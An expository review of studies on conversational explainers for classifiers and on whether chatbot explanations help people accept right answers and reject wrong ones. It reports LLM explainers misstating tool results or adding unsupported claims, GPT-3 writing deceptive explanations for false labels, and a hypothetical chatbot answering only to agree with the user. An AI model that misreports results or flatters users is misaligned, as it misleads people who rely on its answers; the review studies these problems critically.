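In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) argue that explanations in natural language are more plausible than other kinds and may therefore cause unwarranted trust. In their example, a classifier labels "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as a positive film review. A generated explanation might be "Unpredictable comedies are funny", which sounds sensible but doesn't reveal whether "unpredictable" influenced the classifier. They still want a conversational explainer to offer such explanations, together with more faithful methods, because a list of word weights is hard to take in.

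Their proposal reflects the best argument for measuring satisfaction, which is that people don't use explanations they find unclear, even faithful ones. Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support. Participants who only reread the explanations came to find them slightly harder to use and became slightly less inclined to use them in future, while those who talked to EMCEE came to find them easier to use and became more inclined to use them. However, the study did not follow up on whether participants acted on these stated intentions.

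Satisfaction ratings are therefore reasonable for choosing between two wordings of the same explanation, provided that both preserve what the explanation method returned. Trust ratings need more caution because a higher rating is not always better. If the loan classifier is often wrong, a good explanation should make the loan officer trust the classifier less.

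## Experiments with chat interfaces that explain another model

Researchers test whether a loan officer trusts a classifier only when it is right, which a trust rating doesn't show, by giving people a task with a known right answer and varying the explanations they receive. Results for conversational explainers have been mixed. People found facts about a model far more reliably with a new chat interface than with an older one, and they predicted a model's output better after questioning an explainer than after reading a report. But when people used explanations to decide on loans, they became worse at overriding wrong advice, and they did worst when a language model ran the chat.

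### From a question to an answer

A conversational explainer has to work out what the user wants to know, compute the answer, and put it into words. Suppose a user asks "What if the glucose was 50?" about a classifier that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. The explainer must recognise a what-if question, identify the feature and its new value, run the classifier on the changed profile, and report the new prediction. For other questions, it runs a feature-importance method such as SHAP, or a counterfactual method, which searches for a small change to the input that flips the prediction.

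The results of these calls vary in reliability. A what-if answer is exact because the classifier computes it. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the classifier on the changed input, although other changes might have worked too. A feature-importance score is an estimate that no single run of the classifier can confirm.

TalkToModel, a conversational explainer that Slack and colleagues published in 2023, uses separate components to answer a question. A fine-tuned language model translates the question into a command in a fixed grammar, which defines the operations the system can perform. For example, "Why did patient 81 get this result?" would become a command to select patient 81 and then compute feature importance. Rules track the conversation, and a template turns the result into a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues trace this design to GUS, a dialogue system from 1977.

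Templates make it hard for the chat interface to add claims that the explanation method did not return. But the whole design is rigid, because each new dataset needs its own grammar and a set of example questions with their translations. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, put the number of phrases needed at around 40,000 per dataset and let users click on ready-made questions instead.

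TalkToModel is also weak at follow-up questions. Its grammar has operators that refer back to the previous selection or operation, but these don't cover all the ways people refer to earlier turns. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, TalkToModel correctly handles a question about a glucose level of 50. When the user then asks, "What if it was 105?", TalkToModel leaves the glucose at 50, sets the patient's body mass index to 105, and predicts diabetes.

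SimXAI, which Nguyen and colleagues developed later, replaces the separate components with a single language model that can call functions. The model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, and needs no further training for a new dataset. It receives descriptions of 11 functions, covering what each does, what inputs it needs and what it returns. One function returns the classifier's prediction, and the other ten answer questions about the prediction, the model or the data. For every message, the language model goes through the same steps:

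1. It decides whether the question needs a function. If not, it answers from its own knowledge.
2. It picks a function and takes the necessary inputs from the question.
3. If an input is missing, it searches the earlier conversation, and it asks the user if it finds nothing there.
4. It calls the function and writes a reply based on the result.

In the glucose conversation, SimXAI understood that "it" meant glucose and correctly reported that the prediction stayed the same.

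Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often SimXAI picks the right function. It did so for 86% of 462 single questions and 88% of 26 questions in short conversations. In longer conversations, it did so for 92.5% of questions about a model that classifies texts as positive or negative, and for 96% of questions about a model that predicts heart rate. GPT-5.1 wrote these longer conversations, and five members of the research group rated their realism 3.75 out of 5 on average.

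The scores measure only the choice of function, not the inputs. TalkToModel's mistake about the body mass index would have counted as correct, because the system chose the right what-if function but filled in the wrong values. A separate check, more relevant to such mistakes, covered questions that depended on earlier turns. SimXAI used the context coherently in 90.9% of its replies to these questions about texts and 94.7% of those about heart rate.

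### Whether the reply preserves the result

A language model that writes the reply can distort what the explanation method returned. To measure response-to-tool faithfulness, Nguyen and colleagues prepared the correct function output by hand for each question in a test set, then judged whether SimXAI's reply preserved it without unsupported additions. The reply did so for 93.6% of the questions about texts and 91.5% of those about heart rate. The paper reports a test set of 71 questions, but no split of 71 questions into two groups produces both percentages, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

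A user gets a good answer only if SimXAI both picks the right function and words the result correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, multiplying the scores from the longer conversations suggests that it does both for about 87% of the questions about texts and 88% of those about heart rate. The measure excludes questions that SimXAI answers from its own knowledge, because there is no function output to compare the answers with.

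Nguyen and colleagues tried to automate the check with an LLM judge, which agreed with the human verdicts about 90% of the time. They consider this promising, but the human annotators had approved over 91% of the replies, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them at least as often. The share of unfaithful replies that the judge caught would be a more useful figure.

Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared templates with a language model in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025). They took 20 exchanges from a template-based explainer for credit and diabetes predictions. For each exchange, a GPT model wrote an alternative reply from the same underlying explanation, with instructions to invent nothing. They call the model GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the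 replies from 1 to 5.

Both groups found the language model's replies significantly more coherent, plausible and useful. They differed on factual correctness:

| Type of explanation | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (SHAP) | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactual | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
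| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts rated the language model's replies significantly lower than the templates overall, while none of the differences in laypeople's ratings was significant. The SHAP replies did worst with both groups, and Feustel and colleagues traced the problem to a chart. To help lay users, the original explainer had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. The language model received a description of this chart and an instruction about its direction, but sometimes interpreted the bars in the usual way. This mistake can make a factor that helped an applicant look like one that hurt them. Laypeople still preferred the language model's SHAP replies to the templates.

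These ratings are weaker evidence than the SimXAI test, in which annotators compared each reply with a prepared output. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, agreement on factual correctness was close to zero (0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, where 1 is perfect). The experts gave the language model lower ratings on average, but they didn't agree on which replies were wrong. They agreed somewhat more in their SHAP ratings (0.30), so the largest gap in the table is more believable than the others. A technical fault also hid the SHAP charts from some participants, so the researchers had to collect extra ratings.

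A reply can reproduce its source exactly and still misinform the user about the classifier if the source is about something else. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues added general knowledge about lending and diabetes to a template-based explainer. In their sample conversation, a user learns that the checking account had the most influence on the rejection and asks for more detail. The explainer replies that lenders often view direct deposits of income favourably. This may be true of lenders, but direct deposits are not among the inputs the researchers list for the classifier.

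To see how such additions affect people, the researchers trained one classifier on correct data and another on the same data with every label swapped, which made it systematically wrong. Each of 80 people questioned one of these classifiers, once with the general knowledge and once without. The researchers expected the general knowledge to make people more sceptical of the swapped classifier. They report that it increased agreement with the AI's decisions and made them seem more plausible, and that the size of the effect differed between lending and diabetes. They warn that adding general knowledge could lead people to accept flawed decisions.

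### Looking up facts about the model

People preferred TalkToModel to a dashboard in its original evaluation, but Mindlin and colleagues object that this doesn't show users understood the model any better. In the SimXAI study, Nguyen and colleagues had 30 laypeople use both the original TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI as its chat interface, in random order. Both versions used the same diabetes data, classifier and explanation methods. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers on each version.

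| | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Chat turns | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Participants chose "unable to answer" 24 times with each version, so SimXAI's advantage came from fewer wrong answers rather than from participants giving up less often. Eighty percent preferred SimXAI overall. Their ratings of TalkToModel poorly reflected how badly it had served them. They rated the accuracy of its responses 3.63 out of 5 on average, although 41% of the answers they submitted with it were wrong.

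The improvement is large, and the chat interface must have caused it, since nothing else changed. But the questions were easy once the explainer had parsed them. They included how many features the dataset has, what the classifier predicts for a certain patient, which three features matter most for that prediction, and how the prediction would change if one value went up. The function output contains the answer to each of these. The study therefore measures whether people can obtain a result and read it correctly.

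The experiment does not test whether the explanation methods are faithful to the classifier. If the feature-importance method had ranked the wrong feature first, participants who repeated that answer would still have received credit.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who can look up a classifier's prediction for one patient may still be unable to predict its output for the next. Mindlin and colleagues therefore measured simulatability, here meaning how well people could predict the model's output. Their model used a person's profile to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

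Participants first classified ten people by intuition alone. In the learning phase, they worked through ten modified profiles. For each one, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction with explanations, and then predicted the output for a slightly different version. Finally, they predicted without help how the model would classify the original ten people.

In the learning phase, about half the participants received a report with all the explanations at once. The others clicked on ready-made questions and saw the answers one by one in a chat window. The questions covered the most and least important features, the changes that would flip the prediction, the conditions that would keep it the same, and the effect of changing a single feature.

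The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the chat group did significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). Based on the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen member of the chat group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ in their confidence or in how well they thought they understood the model, so a questionnaire would not have shown the benefit. They also did not differ on the modified profiles they saw right after each explanation. This is puzzling, because better understanding should have helped there too.

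The results also call for caution because the analysis included only 107 of the 200 participants. The researchers had added a "work-life balance" attribute with random values to each profile, and the explanations always listed it as the least important. They excluded people who gave it as a reason for their final predictions, treating them as inattentive. But someone who relied on it may have read the explanations carefully and misunderstood them. Excluding such people removes some of the failures that the experiment should count, and it affects the comparison if one format produced more of these failures than the other.

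Every group in the study saw the model's predictions with explanations during the learning phase, so the result shows that the chat was better than the report, but not how much of the learning came from the explanations.

Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 chat users who improved most with 15 who improved little or not at all. Those who improved most asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing one feature. They typically started by asking which features mattered most, whereas the others more often started with questions about single features. But both groups rated the single-feature explanations as the least useful. More motivated people may both ask more and learn more, so this pattern doesn't prove that the choice of questions caused the improvement.

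### Deciding whether to follow the model

Loan officers don't need to predict the classifier, because they can see its advice. They need to know when to reject it. He and colleagues studied this with 306 people, each of whom judged ten loan applications before and after seeing the classifier's advice. The participants belonged to one of five groups:

- One group saw the advice without any explanation.
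- The dashboard group could open five kinds of explanation through tabs.
- The button chat offered the same explanations through ready-made questions and menus.
- The feedback chat also compared the classifier's reasons with the three features that the participant had named as most important.
- The LLM chat used GPT-4, and participants could type whatever they liked.

The researchers chose ten applications so that the advice was right for seven of them (70%). In a pilot without advice, people got about 60% right.

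The switch fraction is how often participants who initially disagreed with the advice switched to it. The table also gives relative AI reliance (RAIR), the rate of switching to correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR), the rate of keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice.

| Group | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Final agreement with advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
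| No explanation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Button chat | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Feedback chat | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| LLM chat | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People switched to the advice much more often when they received explanations of any kind. Some of these switches were beneficial, but only the button chat significantly improved RAIR over no explanation. RSR fell significantly in every group that received explanations, from 0.57 without them to 0.11 with the LLM chat, whose RSR was also significantly lower than the dashboard's. The feedback chat was meant to make people think critically about the advice, but its results did not differ significantly from the button chat's.

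RSR is a coarse measure here because each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice and may have started out wrong on some of those applications. The last two columns of the table provide a check on it. Let r be the number of times a participant's final decision rejects wrong advice, and w the number of times it rejects right advice. Over ten applications, r + w = 10 × (1 − agreement), and 7 + r − w = 10 × accuracy.

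For the group without explanations, solving these equations gives r = 0.9 and w = 1.7. On average, people in this group rejected 0.9 of the three pieces of wrong advice and 1.7 of the seven pieces of right advice. For the LLM chat, the averages are 0.2 and 0.9. The explanations prevented about as many mistakes as they caused, so accuracy hardly changed. It did not differ significantly between the groups, and none of them reached the 70% that people would have scored by following all of the advice. Accuracy alone would not have shown that people with the LLM chat caught almost none of the classifier's errors.

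### Understanding, and the feeling of it

In their hypothesis test, He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard, the button chat and the feedback chat in how well people felt they understood the AI system. This result does not support the claim in their abstract that a conversational interface can give users a better understanding of the system than a dashboard can. People with explanations found the system more understandable and predictable than people without them, but the dashboard and the chats did not differ significantly here either.

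The researchers also measured "objective feature understanding" by comparing the three features that a participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking. The LLM chat did significantly worse on this measure than the other three interfaces. However, agreement with SHAP reflects understanding of the classifier only to the extent that SHAP is faithful to the classifier, and the study did not examine whether it is.

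The low score is surprising because people using the LLM chat requested SHAP explanations more often than those using the other chats. GPT-4's wording may have obscured the ranking, much as the language model in the template comparison misread SHAP charts. Confirming this would require checking GPT-4's replies against the SHAP output.

He and colleagues suggest that over-reliance stems from an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. On this account, people who have explored several explanations feel that they understand how the classifier works, especially when the conversation is polished, so they stop questioning it.

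Some of the data fit the idea that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the influential features were no more accurate than others (a correlation of 0.05), but they were less likely to stick to a right answer against wrong advice (−0.29). However, people whose chosen features matched SHAP's ranking more closely were also less likely to stick to a right answer (−0.30), even though they were more accurate overall (0.33). An illusion of understanding can't easily explain why these people over-relied on the classifier, since they had a better grasp of its reasons, at least as SHAP ranks them.

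The study did not measure the illusion itself, and other causes are possible. People with the LLM chat may have been tired, since they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people without explanations. Some also asked GPT-4 whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, so they were using it for a second opinion as well as for explanations. The LLM chat was not part of the preregistered study, for which the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. They added it later and recruited its participants separately, so its results need confirmation more than the others do. The fall in RSR from 0.57 to between 0.23 and 0.29 does not have this weakness because it occurred in the preregistered groups.

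### Why the results differ

The experiments used different standards for a right answer. In the SimXAI study, an answer was right if it matched the output of a function, so an interface that calls the right function and clearly reports the result gives people most of what they need to answer correctly. In the income study, the right answer in the final test was the model's prediction, even if the model was wrong about the person's income. In the loan study, the right answer was whether the applicant was creditworthy, and no explanation of the classifier contains that information.

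SHAP lists the main factors behind a loan rejection whether or not the rejection was correct. Someone who understood the classifier perfectly could predict all its mistakes, but would need some knowledge of lending to recognise them as mistakes. The same explanations could therefore improve people's predictions of a model while making them worse at rejecting its bad advice.

The studies also compared chat with different alternatives. Mindlin and colleagues compared it with a report that presented everything at once. In the loan study, both the dashboard and the button chat let people choose which explanation to open, and the two groups did not differ significantly in understanding. Perhaps people learn more when they choose what to see, whether or not they do so in a chat. Adding a dashboard group to the income study would test this.

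The choice of data also affects how well people do. Mindlin and colleagues first tried their prediction task with diabetes data and 80 computer science students. The students struggled with the medical terms and had trouble remembering numerical thresholds and applying them to the next patient. Some resorted to guessing, so the researchers switched to income data with mostly non-numerical features. The SimXAI study used diabetes data with laypeople, who got 92.1% of their answers right. But they could look everything up as they went, so their score is little evidence that they could have predicted the classifier's output for a new patient with the chat closed.

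## Experiments on whether a chatbot's reasons lead users to rely on it correctly

Chat assistants usually give reasons when they answer factual questions. Users often can't check the answers themselves, so they may accept or reject them based on the reasons. To test whether the reasons help, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accept. In most of these experiments, one-sided reasons didn't help people reject wrong answers, and they often led people to accept more of them.

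### What people do with ChatGPT's reasons

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person got a general factual question, a question about health or law, and a maths problem, and could send as many messages as they liked. Across 48 attempts, ChatGPT's first reply was right 34 times, wrong 13 times, and gave no answer once. People agreed with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

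The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 attempts, although their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

Checking sources seemed to help more. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles with every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources and noticed the mistake. Over both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, 7 of them after checking sources.

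Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's replies were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, often because a reply went step by step or cited sources. Kim and colleagues, however, use "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe the model's computation.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed this up with a preregistered experiment on 308 people, who answered eight questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations, one per question. The questions had two possible answers and came from books of surprising facts. In a pilot, fewer than half the participants answered any given question correctly.

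| Theta's reply | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers. Without support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, presumably because the truth was surprising.

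Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase both appropriate reliance and over-reliance. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10.0, and the difference between these two effects was significant.

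When Theta explained its answer, participants rated how well it justified that answer almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones.

The benefit of sources depends on their quality, and the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

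Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

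Theta was right only half the time, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is much less often than real chatbots. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate chatbot, adding the explanation would increase the number of correct final answers when the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. People would still catch fewer of its mistakes than with sources alone.

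### Bogus reasons in a song contest

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the AI reached its prediction. They asked 80 people to judge ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, each of which had come either first or last. Participants read the lyrics, listened to a 20-second clip and made their own guesses, then saw the predictions of an AI that had supposedly learned from artists' names, countries and lyrics.

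The AI did not exist. The software chose predictions so that half were right and about half of each participant's correct guesses were contradicted. Forty people saw only the predictions. The other 40 also saw explanations by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main influence on the prediction.

Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's prediction at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't. The difference was not significant. In both groups, people switched in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The result is weak evidence that bogus explanations make people more sceptical, but it raises the question of why the explanations didn't persuade more people.

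Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to their first guesses. That can't be the whole reason, because He and colleagues also had people decide first, and explanations still made them switch to the loan classifier's advice much more often. People also had less to gain from the advice when judging songs, because they were more accurate than the simulated AI (63% to 70% against 50%), whereas people judging loans on their own were less accurate than the classifier. The people judging songs had also heard the music, which the AI supposedly had not. In a pilot, people who watched a video of the performance were right 84% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had only text.

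Chance differences between the groups may also have affected the results. Before seeing any predictions, the group that later received explanations spent longer on the songs and guessed 70% correctly, compared with 63% in the other group. It also included three people who knew several of the songs. People with better first guesses had less reason to change them.

The explanations didn't make people follow the AI more, but people who received them reported more trust in it. Their median trust score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 without explanations, but only 31 of the 80 participants completed this questionnaire. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that shows the evidence for a language model's claims about research papers lowered people's trust in the model without significantly changing how much they relied on it.

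The song contest also shows how hard it is to recognise an unfaithful explanation. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, but no participant pointed out that an AI trained on names, countries and lyrics could not have known about either.

### Longer reasons and misleading ones

People may judge reasons partly by their length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran several experiments with 301 people in total. Each participant saw one of three language models' answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

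The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' computations therefore contained useful information about which answers to trust, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

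Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations' length. Depending on the model, the median long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the median short one 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, stated only how sure the model was of its answer. People were more confident with short explanations than with the bare statement, and most confident with long ones. But the longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference.

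People judged the model's answers better when the wording of the explanation matched the model's probability. The explanations in this experiment began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's actual confidence. The researchers reanalysed only the cases where the phrase fitted the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right from wrong answers better than with ordinary explanations. However, people's own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

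Explanations can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, getting half of them wrong, and people could revise their ratings. About half the participants saw only the label, and the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, which was already outdated when the study appeared.

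The effect sizes appear in a preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation for the wrong label increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, each by a little under half. Explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when their reasons didn't logically support the label.

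The study's best-known claim, that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, should be treated with more caution. Danry and colleagues measured persuasion by how far people moved their ratings. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. If most people's first ratings were correct, deceptive explanations could have moved ratings further than honest ones without being more convincing.

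The preprint also reports results for trivia, but at least one of its examples is wrong. It counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their expertise highly were not reliably better at judging the models' answers. In the study by Danry and colleagues, people who claimed more knowledge of a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a misleading explanation.

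### Showing people the reasoning text

Many newer language models write a long reasoning text before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this text helps people judge the answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

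The experiment compared five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, one also saw R1's full reasoning text, and one also saw a summary of that text, which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The other two groups saw the answers with explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. One group's explanations gave arguments for the answer, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

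Palod and colleagues report the percentage of right answers that people accepted (r) and the percentage of all their judgements that were correct (a). Since half the answers were right, the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted is 100 + r − 2a.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong (calculated) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
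| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

These figures don't fit the paper's abstract very well. According to the abstract, reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But reasoning text increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. Reasoning text and the two-sided explanation also produced the same share of correct judgements, though only the two-sided explanation noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people per group, differences of a few points may well be due to chance.

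The one-sided arguments seem to cause the most over-reliance, raising acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. They also most closely resemble the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which produced a similar increase. The summaries had little effect on whether users accepted right or wrong answers.

Participants found the reasoning text and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. Yet the reasoning text was the only material R1 had written before answering, so only it could have influenced the answer.

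The layout of reasoning text may also affect how well people judge it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. They had GPT-5 solve maths, logic and factual problems in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. People preferred formats that started with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often, and they trusted these formats highly but were less willing to check them.

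*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap between opinion and performance. People found its redesigned reasoning text for maths problems more useful and easier to use than the standard kind, but they were not significantly better at judging whether the reasoning was right, nor more likely to correct it. The redesigned text was considerably longer, which may have offset some of its advantages.

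### Better decisions without true reasons

Users rely on a chatbot correctly when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. A faithful explanation can help them do this, but it doesn't always. Suppose a user asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, seeming to expect a yes, and the chatbot says yes only to agree with them. A faithful explanation would reveal this, and the user would probably reject the wrong answer.

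If the user instead seems to expect a no, and the chatbot says no for the same bad reason, its answer is right. A faithful explanation might lead the user to reject that answer, while an unfaithful one that cited population figures would lead them to accept it. The faithful explanation would therefore score better on a test of reliance in the first case, and the unfaithful one would score better in the second.

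None of these experiments measured how faithful the explanations were, and in several of them the explanation could not have described how the answer was produced. Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT a right or wrong answer and asked it why that answer was correct. Danry and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete sentences that already stated the answer, such as "This is TRUE because...". The song contest used no real AI, so there was no model computation to explain. Palod and colleagues used real reasoning text from R1 but did not test whether it reflected the model's computation, and Lim and colleagues explicitly decline to treat such text as a faithful record.

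To test whether faithfulness itself helps users, researchers would have to compare faithful explanations with equally plausible unfaithful ones for the same answers. Spillner and colleagues planned their song contest as preparation for such an experiment. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues that comes close. In it, people who saw only one kind of explanation found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. But this result concerns stated trust, which the song contest and *PaperTrail* suggest can change without any change in reliance.

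It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to everyday use. Kim and colleagues showed participants a single fixed reply. Participants could write a follow-up question but never saw an answer to it. Records of real conversations avoid this problem, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next and reveal little about what users believe and decide.

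## Tests of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

After reading a chatbot's explanation of an answer, a person can try to predict how it would answer a similar question. Researchers can check the prediction by asking the chatbot that question, so they don't need to know the correct answer or the model's real reasons. These tests measure simulatability, and some researchers also use them to measure faithfulness. In recent tests, language models predicted another model's answers better after reading its explanations. Explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

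### How the test works

Suppose a language model predicts which employees will soon leave a company. It says that one woman will leave and gives her short time at the company as the main reason. An observer, who can be a person or another language model, then has to predict the model's answer for a similar employee who has been there for four years. The full test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
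2. The researchers prepare a counterfactual, a changed version of the question.
3. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The observer makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
5. The model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers check both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′), where P is the observer, x the original question, y the model's answer, x′ the counterfactual and e the explanation. Only the second prediction uses e, so the change in accuracy over many questions measures how much the explanations helped the observer.

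In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues turn the two accuracies into a score called the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observers' mistakes. A gain of 1 means observers with explanations predict every answer correctly, 0 means the explanations don't change their accuracy, and a negative gain means the explanations make their predictions worse.

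Dividing the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement makes the score sensitive to observers' starting accuracy. A nine-point gain gives a score of 0.18 if observers start at 50% and 0.90 if they start at 90%. When observers are nearly always right to begin with, a handful of predictions can change the score a lot.

The score also depends on what observers know before they read the explanation. In one check, Mayne and colleagues compared observers who had the original answer and explanation with observers who had only the counterfactual. The smallest model in the check showed the largest gain in this comparison, although its explanations had added the least in the standard test. That model chose the same option almost every time, and observers could learn this from its original answer alone.

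### An earlier test without a baseline

Older simulatability tests often asked observers to predict the model's answer to the same question it had explained. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that the explanation may then give the answer away, so they used counterfactuals, which are different but related questions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

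In one of their examples, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, yet it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

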